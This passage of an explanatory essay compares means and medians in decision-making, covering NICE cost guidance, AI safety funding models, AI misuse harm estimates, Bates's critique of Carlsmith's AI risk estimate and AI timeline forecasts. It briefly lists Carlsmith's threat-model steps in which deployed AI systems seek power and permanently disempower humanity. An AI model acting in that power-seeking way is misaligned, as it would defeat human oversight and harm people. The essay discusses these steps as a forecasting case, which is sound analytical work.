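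The premise that the payer must choose now is the weakest of the three. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* describes treatments whose high initial costs are offset only by later health benefits. A payer that adopts one and then reverses the decision can't recover the money, so waiting for a trial to finish may be better even when the expected net benefit is positive. *Decision curve analysis* also defends using significance tests at an earlier stage, since analysts would normally compare only drugs that trials have shown to work. Neither point justifies reporting medians instead of means.

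### Current guidance

NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, has built expected values into its rules. According to the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, research by Claxton and his colleagues there shaped the 2008 and 2013 editions of NICE's methods guide.

In its current manual, last reviewed in March 2026, NICE tells companies to report the expected value of each cost component and of the total cost. They must calculate the cost per QALY as expected additional cost divided by expected additional QALYs. NICE also asks for expected net health benefit with a QALY valued at £25,000 and at £35,000. For example, a treatment that on average costs an extra £6,000 and adds 0.2 QALYs has a cost per QALY of £30,000. Its net health benefit is 0.2 − 6,000/25,000, or −0.04 QALYs,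 at £25,000 per QALY and about +0.03 QALYs at £35,000.

Under the manual, companies must report both the mean and the probability that the treatment is cost-effective, and the committee is supposed to consider the spread of results. The spread supplements the mean but does not replace it. The committee also prefers means from a full simulation of the model.

### Outliers and small samples

Some readers were unconvinced by *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* at the time. In replies on the BMJ's website, one reader pointed out that systems for funding and comparing hospitals had long trimmed unusually expensive patients from the data. Another called reliance on the mean for highly skewed data "counter-intuitive and clearly misleading".

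Trimming can make sense for comparing the ordinary work of two hospitals, but a budget must also cover the patients left out. If an analyst drops the patients who cost 12 from the earlier example, the mean falls to 1.5 and the budget to 1,500. Mihaylova and colleagues make the same criticism of statistical methods that discard extreme values. Those methods are based on the assumption that the extremes are contaminated data, but very high healthcare costs are usually real.

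The second reader suggested reporting how common the outliers are and what they cost, alongside a summary of the other patients. This is a useful way to present the data, and the mean can be calculated from it, since two thirds of patients at an average of 1.5 and one third at 12 gives 5 again. The reader's stronger point was that the share of very expensive patients may differ from place to place. If it were one fifth instead of one third, the mean would be 3.6. A planner should therefore test how the mean changes with that share, particularly if the trial took place in an unusual hospital.

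Small samples are a more serious problem, because one patient can move the mean a long way. In a trial of home oxygen that Barber and Thompson cite, one group had a mean yearly cost of $8,870 and a standard deviation of $11,580. The standard error of the mean would be about $2,600 with 20 such patients, or 29% of the mean, and about $370 with 1,000. Mihaylova and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on methods and found no sample size that is always enough. A few hundred patients may be enough if the data are fairly well behaved, but several thousand may be too few if the costs combine heavy tails, many zeros and several peaks.

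The payer needs an estimate of the mean, even a noisy one, and a precise estimate of the median can't replace it. When the sample is small, it is better to report a wide interval around the mean or collect more data. But more data won't help if the costs themselves are wrong. *Cost data for individual patients included in clinical studies* found poor costing methods in 45 trial-based evaluations and criticized researchers for seeming more concerned with the statistics.

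### Patients and hospitals that pay their own bills

The argument from totals depends on who pays. The total over 1,000 people is irrelevant to a patient who pays for her own treatment. Thompson and Barber accept that the median can describe a "typical" cost for an individual, and O'Hagan and Stevens examine another patient-level measure, the probability that a treatment is cost-effective for an individual. Treatment A costs less than treatment B for two patients in three. But a patient who could not afford a bill of 12 might well prefer B, which always costs 3, so the median isn't necessarily the right guide for her either.

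NICE avoids the issue by counting only costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care. Costs that patients pay themselves count only if public funds reimburse them, and where reimbursement varies, analysts average it across all patients. Companies may present unreimbursed costs separately. Because NICE has chosen to leave these costs out, a treatment can look cheap partly because families bear some of the expense.

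A small hospital with a fixed budget is an intermediate case. If it treats ten patients with costs of 1, 2 or 12, its expected bill is 50, but there is an 8% chance that the bill will exceed 70, which is 40% above the mean. For 1,000 patients, a bill 40% above the mean is practically impossible. The small hospital can use the mean to compare treatments, but it needs a high quantile of its total bill to decide how much to hold in reserve, as the firm does for its fraud losses.

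### When the argument carries over to a forecast

The health economists' case is strong when one payer bears all the costs, there are many cases with largely independent costs, and each extra pound matters equally to the payer. The last condition matters less when there are many independent cases, because the total is then nearly certain and even a cautious payer can plan around it. With few cases, the mean is the right basis for a decision only if the payer is indifferent to risk over the range of possible bills.

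Forecasts often fail the second condition because their skewed distribution usually describes uncertainty about a single outcome. In a trial, it describes differences between patients, which average out. Suppose the 1, 2 and 12 are three equally likely prices for a new drug, and every patient will pay the same price. The bill for 1,000 patients will then be 1,000, 2,000 or 12,000. It will never equal its mean of 5,000, and treating more patients will not bring the bill per patient any closer to 5.

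The argument from totals no longer applies here, because there is only one draw. That leaves Claxton's argument, which doesn't require averaging across patients but assumes that the payer values money and health linearly. A small clinic that would have to close if it faced a bill of 12,000 has no reason to value them that way.

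## Why AI cost-effectiveness and risk models report means

A foundation that funds AI safety projects usually has more reason than the small clinic to judge by the mean. It makes many grants, one failure won't close it, and it cares about the total good it does. If it values each extra unit of good as much as the last, it should choose the set of projects with the highest expected total. Expected values add up across projects, so it can rank projects by expected impact per dollar and fund them from the top until the money runs out. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests also setting one cost-effectiveness threshold above which funders should definitely support a project, and a lower one below which they definitely should not.

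Ranking programmes requires a common unit. Models built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, count "quality-adjusted research years". *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses this unit to compare programmes as different as a university student group and research stipends for undergraduates.

The mean of impact per dollar can mislead when the cost is uncertain too. Suppose a project will produce 10 research years and is equally likely to cost $1 million or $9 million. The two ratios average 5.6 research years per million dollars. But a foundation that funded many such projects would get only 2 per million, because the expensive ones would use up most of its money. The foundation therefore needs expected impact divided by expected cost.

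### Projects that usually achieve nothing

Many AI safety projects will most likely have no effect. A report by Rethink Priorities compares twelve hypothetical projects that each spend $100 million on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Its headline figure is the mean number of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is a lost year of healthy life. This figure counts only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years. Four of the projects have an 80% chance of no effect on the risk, an 11% chance of lowering it and a 9% chance of raising it.

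| Project | Risk reduction per $1 billion if it succeeds (percentage points) | Mean DALYs averted per $1,000 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 13 | 0 |
| Scenario 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 47 | 0 |
| Scenario 9 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 806 | 0 |
| Scenario 12 | 5 to 10 | 6,320 | 0 |

The medians are all zero because each project has an 80% chance of doing nothing. A funder who ranked by the median would rate these four projects equally, although their means differ by a factor of almost 500. For comparison, the report's mean for anti-malaria bed nets is 19. Rethink Priorities considers Scenario 12 implausible and Scenario 9 possible but not conservative, so the high means depend heavily on the assumed size of a success.

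The median can also depend on where the simulation stops. In Scenario 7, spending $100 million on the project has an 81% chance of lowering the risk, typically by about 0.01 percentage points. If the model records the change in risk, the median is a small reduction. If it also simulates whether a catastrophe happens, the project makes a difference in only about one run in 10,000, and the median is zero. The mean benefit is the same either way, because a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe has the same expected value whether or not the model simulates the catastrophe.

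In each run, Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool, randomly determines whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, so that users can see how likely they are to waste their money. This makes the mean harder to estimate. With 150,000 runs, a project like Scenario 7 would affect the outcome in about 15 of them. When the researchers allowed for a long future, the estimated mean switched between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and settled only after billions of runs. The mean was still the right quantity for a risk-neutral funder, but it depended on rare outcomes that most sets of runs sampled poorly.

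Some funders are not risk-neutral about their own impact. They may mind spending $100 million for no effect, and mind making matters worse even more. In the comparison of twelve projects, slight aversion of this kind was enough to make every project with a high chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing, including Scenario 9, despite its mean of 806. These funders need to know the 80% chance of no effect and the 9% chance of harm as well as the mean.

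### Expected harm in models of AI misuse

Murray and colleagues also lead with means in their cyberattack models. For each type of attack, they report expected yearly losses worldwide when attackers use AI, divided by expected losses when they don't. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Their combined distribution was so skewed that more than three quarters of the probability lay below the mean, the headline figure. If the distribution were lognormal, its log-scale standard deviation would have to be above 1.35, and its mean would be at least 2.5 times its median.

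A regulator can add up the mean harms from several types of attack, just as a hospital adds up mean costs. It can also estimate the harm due to AI by subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for AI misuse should be based on expected harm, and it separates out the harm that AI adds. It applies the method of Murray and colleagues to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but finds too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

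A mean also depends on how confident the forecasters are. In two of the nine models, covering espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses fell when attackers gained access to current AI. Murray and colleagues had used a language model to simulate the experts for these scenarios. They attribute the fall to the simulated experts thinking AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and to their giving narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates had. The narrower ranges could have lowered the mean by themselves. If the firm with the $10 million median fraud loss reduced its log-scale standard deviation from 1.5 to 1 and kept the same median, its mean loss would fall from $30.8 million to $16.5 million. Anyone comparing two means should therefore check whether the forecasters became more optimistic or only more certain.

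The distributions in these models describe uncertainty about the *expected* yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. If the 90th percentile is $5 billion, there is a 10% chance that the long-run average exceeds $5 billion, which is different from a 10% chance that harm exceeds $5 billion in a given year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds some amount. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

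### Betting on an uncertain probability

The same choice arises when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. Suppose an analyst is unsure how likely a certain AI catastrophe is. She gives a 55% chance that the risk is 0.1%, a 35% chance that it is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The median risk is 0.1%. The mean is

0.55 × 0.1% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.10 × 60% = 7.8%

For a single event, she should bet using the mean probability, 7.8%. By the law of total probability, the probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is, which is how the mean is calculated.

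A ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth 10 cents if the risk is 0.1%, $5 if it is 5% and $60 if it is 60%. Its average value, weighted by the analyst's probabilities for those three risks, is $7.80. If she used the median risk to price the ticket, she would sell it for 10 cents and expect to lose $7.70.

The spread of her uncertainty doesn't affect this bet, so she should pay the same for the ticket as she would if she were certain that the risk was 7.8%.

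### Repeated exposure to the same unknown risk

The spread does matter if she faces the risk more than once. Suppose there are ten periods, each with the same unknown risk, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others.

| Risk per period | Probability that this is the true risk | Chance of at least one event in ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 1% |
| 5% | 35% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | over 99.9% |

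Averaging the last column, with the middle one as weights, gives a 25% chance of at least one event. Putting the mean risk into the formula instead would give 1 − (1 − 0.078)^10, or 56%, more than twice as high.

The shortcut fails because much of the mean comes from the 60% case. If the risk is that high, the event will almost certainly happen within the first few periods, so later periods add very little to the chance that it happens at all. That chance, 1 − (1 − r)^n, flattens out as r rises, so its average over several values of r is lower than its value at the average r.

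The expected number of events is 0.78 by either method, so the mean is enough to estimate the total damage from events that can recur, such as frauds. For an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, the analyst has to calculate the long-run probability for each possible risk and then average the results.

She will also update her estimate after each period. After one period without an event, the 60% case becomes less likely, and her mean risk for the next period falls from 7.8% to 4.5%. If the event does happen in the first period and can recur, her mean risk for the next one rises to 47%. The shortcut leaves out these updates and keeps the risk at 7.8% throughout.

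### The Fermi paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found a similar error in a much older debate. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations if the universe ought to contain many. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of stars and the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. With one best guess for each factor, the answer can be very large, and the lack of any sign then seems to need a special explanation, one with very few exceptions. If 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves before anyone could notice them, the remaining 1% could still be numerous.

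Some factors in the Drake equation are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord carried this uncertainty through the equation and found that humanity could quite easily be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. Scott Alexander illustrated the point with a coin toss in which heads creates 10 billion alien civilisations and tails creates none. The mean is 5 billion, but finding no aliens would be unsurprising because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

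The 50% is itself a mean, the average over heads and tails of the probability that there are no aliens, so this result is not a general warning against means, although it is sometimes taken as one. The mistake is to average the *number* of civilisations first and then treat that average as known when estimating the chance that there are none. The analyst who put 7.8% into the ten-period formula made the same mistake.

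### Carlsmith's estimate and "Dissolving AI Risk"

The best-known argument for AI catastrophe with a probability at every step is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith asks how likely it is that, by 2070:

1. people will be able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically;
2. they will have strong incentives to do so;
3. systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do;
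4. some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage;
5. this will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered;
6. the result will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so their product is the probability of the whole sequence. Carlsmith first estimated this at about 5% and later raised it to about 10%.

The health economist Alex Bates thought that single numbers hid most of what mattered. His 2022 paper *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, applied the method of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord to a version of this argument. He entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if human-level AI is built. The fund had said that an estimate below 3% would be a major change.

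Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The average answer for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and the six averages multiplied to 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied the six answers.

| Summary of the 5,000 simulated risks | Value |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
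| Median | just under 3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Share of simulations with a risk above 35% | 7.6% |

Bates presented the 1.6% first. To get a geometric mean of odds, he converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averaged the logarithms of the odds and converted the result back to a probability. For the analyst's three possible risks, this method gives 0.8%, compared with a mean of 7.8%.

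The simulated risks are skewed because one low answer makes the product small, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and that the AI risk community had overestimated the danger because people find it hard to reason about skewed uncertainty.

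### The case for the expected risk

Several readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, objected in the comments that the contest had asked for a betting probability, which was 9.65% in Bates's own simulations. One of them showed, without calculating an average, that this probability could not be 1.6%. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

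Another reader proposed a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11, so anyone who used it would turn down a good bet.

The coin-toss illustration doesn't support Bates here either. Alexander's coin determines a number of civilisations, and the mean of that number is a poor guide to whether there are any. One reader pointed out that if the coin instead determines whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the probability of extinction is 18%, the mean of the two. The mean AI risk is the counterpart of the probability that humanity is alone, since both are probabilities averaged over everything the forecaster doesn't know.

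The replies also brought out a problem with comparing 18.7% and 1.6%. Most of the difference, a factor of more than ten, came from changing which average Bates took, and at what stage, rather than from adding uncertainty. When factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so uncertainty about the steps can't lower the mean. At a reader's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic mean answers for the six steps and got 9.74%, almost exactly the simulated mean of 9.65%. He attributed the small gap to missing survey answers. The 18.7% was higher because he had averaged the answers to each step as geometric means of odds.

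Bates accepted that the choice of average decided whether his essay should change the Future Fund's estimate. But he saw both averages as summaries of the full distribution, and said he only weakly preferred his own. He also noted that the contest allowed other conceptions of probability. These points are a reasonable defence of publishing the distribution, but they don't justify reporting 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Some of his critics accepted a separate argument for using geometric means to pool different people's forecasts, but even they said that a forecaster who has settled on a distribution for the risk should bet on its arithmetic mean.

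The mean of 9.65% also has weaknesses. Bates drew each step independently, but someone who expects one step to go badly may well expect the same of the others. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the mean of their product is 25% when they are independent and 41% when they always match. Bates described the method as very brittle when steps are correlated. The method also assumes only one route to catastrophe, so a reader who believes there are several would want to add their probabilities. Neither problem is a reason to prefer the typical case to the mean.

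The low figures were also sensitive to a few answers. When Bates left out the lowest 10% of estimates, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Open Philanthropy, another funder, later gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in its own contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

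### What the typical case tells a planner

Bates's better argument was that if the true risk is probably very low but might be very high, a plan designed for the average may suit neither case. He compared this to a shop ordering trousers with 1.97 legs, the average number per customer. Bates recommended preparing two strategies. If the risk is high, society might give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to avoid disaster. If it is low, society might treat AI more like natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong.

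In the forum discussion he gave the example of a house with a 10% average risk of fire each year. A builder tells the owner that the risk is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of such houses. Over five years, her chance of at least one fire is 22%, whereas a constant risk of 10% would give 41%. More importantly, she now has a reason to find out who wired the house. If it was Smith, she should replace the wiring or sell, and if it wasn't, she can save money on insurance.

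The analyst's three possible risks show how much such information can be worth. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a $60 million safeguard would prevent it. At the mean risk of 7.8%, the expected loss is $78 million, so a risk-neutral planner should buy the safeguard.

Suppose a study could reveal the true risk before the planner decides. She would buy the safeguard only if the risk were 60%, since at 5% the expected loss is $50 million, less than the safeguard's $60 million price. Her expected cost, including the losses she chose to risk, would fall from $60 million to $24 million, so she should be willing to pay up to $36 million for the study. If she already knew the risk was 7.8%, the study would be worth nothing to her.

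Valuing research this way only works if the low-risk and high-risk cases correspond to real differences that someone could discover. Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* doubted that Bates's simulated worlds reflected such differences. An overall risk of 10% can be split into an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. Each split suggests a different value for further research, and a survey that asks for single probabilities gives no basis for choosing between them.

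One reader imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks that making AI safe is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. The second respondent could learn from research now which case is true, but the first could learn nothing about the outcome before 2040. Bates's survey would have recorded the same answer from both.

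## Why AI timeline models report medians

Bates could average his simulated risks because each one was a number between 0 and 1. A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone usually includes the possibility that it never will, perhaps because of a permanent ban, a war or a technical dead end. "Never" can't be averaged with dates, so even a small chance of it rules out an ordinary mean. Most people who model AI timelines therefore report a median date.

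### Why the mean date may not exist

Let T be the number of years until the milestone. The mean of a waiting time equals the area under the curve that shows the chance of still waiting after t years:

E(T) = ∫ P(T > t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

If there is a 15% chance that the milestone never arrives, P(T > t) never falls below 0.15, so every future year adds at least 0.15 to the mean, which is therefore infinite. The mean is still infinite if the chance of "never" is only 1%. If a forecaster doesn't treat "never" as an infinitely late date, the mean is undefined, because that outcome can't be included in the average.

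A simulation can hide this problem because it has to stop at some date. Suppose a model runs to 2100 and records 2100 as the date for the 15% of runs that haven't reached the milestone. The average will look sensible, but it will rise by 15 years if the modeller extends the runs to 2200 and those 15% still haven't reached the milestone.

The mean wait for a milestone can be infinite even when the milestone is certain to arrive. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of some capability, and the forecaster thinks the pace is equally likely to be anything from zero to two doublings a year. The median pace is one doubling a year, so the median wait is ten years. For t above five, the chance of waiting longer than t years is 5/t, which is 10% at 50 years and 1% at 500. This chance falls so slowly that counting waits up to ten times longer always adds 11.5 years to the mean, so the mean grows without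 limit.

Timeline models often divide a remaining distance by an uncertain speed in this way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

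Halving the doubling time would make the date 11 months earlier, in mid-2027, while doubling it would make the date 21 months later, in early 2030. If uplift stopped growing before it reached 20, the milestone would never arrive.

The median depends only on the order of the simulated runs, so the modeller can rank "never" after the latest date and still find the middle. The median is the same whether the last few runs end in 2150, in 2900 or not at all. This method fails only if "never" has at least half of the probability, because then there is no median date.

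### Conditional and unconditional dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2034 and 70% by 2045, with a 15% chance that it arrives after 2045 and a 15% chance that it never does.

The unconditional median is 2034. The milestone arrives in only 85% of cases, so the median given that it arrives is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches half of 85%, or 42.5%. The cumulative probability is 30% in 2030 and 50% in 2034, so straight-line interpolation gives 2030 + 4 × (42.5 − 30)/(50 − 30), or about mid-2032. The conditional median is always earlier than the unconditional one when there is any chance of "never", and the gap widens as that chance grows.

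She could also report a mean given arrival. This mean exists as long as the late dates aren't too spread out, but it depends heavily on the 15% of cases after 2045, about which she has given no details. The results below assume that arrivals in each earlier period fall on average at its midpoint, counting from the start of 2027.

| Average date of the arrivals after 2045 | Mean date given arrival | Median date given arrival |
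|---|---|---|
| 2060 | mid-2037 | mid-2032 |
| 2100 | mid-2044 | mid-2032 |
| 2200 | early 2062 | mid-2032 |

Few people have a considered view on whether a milestone that hasn't arrived by 2045 would come in 2060 or 2200, and few decisions depend on the answer. But that guess would affect a mean date more than any other part of the forecast.

Someone who says they have "a two-year timeline" may mean a conditional mean, a conditional or unconditional median, or nothing so exact. Forecasting sites and surveys that define their terms mostly use a median. The conditional median suits a reader whose plans matter only if the milestone arrives, such as an official drafting rules for the systems that would follow. The unconditional median is right for a decision that also has to make sense if the milestone never arrives, such as whether to build a data centre that would otherwise stand idle.

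A third option is to give the probability of arrival by fixed dates, as in the 30%, 50% and 70% above. These figures already allow for "never", and readers can look up whichever date matters to them. But in a survey, asking for forecasts in this format can affect the answers. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave very different forecasts when they were given years and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for years.

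### Current medians and their spreads

Headlines about a survey can easily omit the condition that the forecast event happens at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers, given in April and May, to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when they would agree if they did.

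The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading gives the median forecast as 2050 but leaves out this condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate because each figure is a median across experts, and no single expert necessarily held all of these views. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

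The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier and have a different condition, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In August 2026 its three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
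| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's row shows why a mean would be a poor headline figure here. His median is about 3.4 years after the forecast, but his 90th percentile is 44 years after, so the latest tenth of outcomes alone adds at least 4.4 years to the mean wait. If every outcome came as early as his percentiles allow, the mean date would be in late 2032, but the true mean could be decades later or infinite.

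These medians have moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

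All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their term for AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo put that chance at 23% in August, according to a reader who quoted the forecast website in a comment to the project.

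Other forecasters think this shift went too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress in automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation will come soon, but expect a delay afterwards, when AI needs data from other fields. He also expects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does. The highest estimates of AI's contribution rely on staff reports that AI makes them much faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts its staff would agree. Answers to a similar question at OpenAI imply a speedup of about 1.3 times.

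Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. His median therefore falls in a different year from the AI Futures Project's, but two forecasts can differ in this way even if one gives a 52% chance by the end of 2027 and the other gives 48%. Reporting the probability by a fixed date makes it easier to see how close two such forecasts are.

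The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before METR's November estimate, and its dates may also be too late because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had done better but were still too slow. The panel's short-term forecasts fit this pattern. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, but a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. These underestimates are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much, because a forecaster who is wrong about the next year's benchmarks may still be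 right about obstacles in the 2030s.

### Whether one date is enough

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should adopt broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones, because well-informed experts disagree by decades and no one is in a good position to decide that their own side has better judgment. Many of these experts also have wide distributions. At the time, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had its mode in 2028 and its median in 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

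Ord thinks a single date misleads readers of forecasts like these. Most people who hear "four years" will understand roughly three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the first year and another 10% to dates more than about 25 years away. If the named year passes without the event, the public may also conclude that the forecaster was wrong. Naming the modal year is especially risky. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their *AI 2027* scenario in what was then their modal year, although their medians were later.

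Ord also suspects that some disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person might warn that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another might reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely, but both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

Not every forecast is as broad as Ord describes. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was only a little over three years wide. But the surprise in November supports Ord's advice, because forecasters who had studied the question for years and had a detailed model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred three months later.

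Broad distributions are harder to explain than dates. One of Ord's readers objected that most people would find three numbers even more confusing than two, and that "between 2030 and 2040" seemed vague and unhelpful to them. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. The equivalent for the forecast with a median of 2034 would be a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 30% chance of no arrival by 2045. That takes hardly more space than the median and is much harder to misread as a prediction for 2034.

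### Two forecasts with the same median

The extra sentence can change what a reader should do. The table compares that forecast with a much narrower one that has the same unconditional median.

| When the milestone arrives | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% | 30% |
| 2030 to 2045 | 94% | 40% |
| After 2045 | 1% | 15% |
| Never | 0% | 15% |

Suppose a government agency can fund three programmes at $10 million each. An emergency team would prevent $100 million of harm if the milestone arrives before 2030, a new inspectorate if it arrives between 2030 and 2045, and a long research programme if it arrives after 2045. Under the narrow forecast, the expected benefits are $5 million, $94 million and $1 million, so only the inspectorate is worth its cost. Under the broad forecast, they are $30 million, $40 million and $15 million, so the agency should fund all three.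 An official who saw only the median, which is 2034 in both forecasts, would probably fund only the inspectorate in either case.

Ord draws a similar conclusion about careers and projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to founding an organisation or a research field, which can have very large effects if there is time to grow. He would like governments to prepare more for early arrival, but thinks that people already working on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

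Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the distribution should be broad but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks their work can make more difference in that case because fewer people are working on the problem now, plans can rely on the world staying much as it is, and an early arrival is more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early. His probabilities differ from Ord's. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

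Suppose each person must prepare either for AI arriving within five years or for later arrival, and the work is useless in the other case. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, preparing for it is better only if work for that case is more than four times as valuable (0.8/0.2 = 4). With a 50% chance, any advantage is enough. If work aimed at early arrival also keeps half its value when AI comes late, its average value under Ord's probabilities is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its full value, so the required advantage falls to about 1.3 times (0.8/0.6). Greenblatt could be right about priorities even if Ord is right about the dates, provided that leverage and transfer are as large as Greenblatt thinks. Neither of them has measured those. The calculation is also for only one more person's work, and the advantage of adding another should shrink as more people prepare for early arrival.

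### Planning for an early percentile

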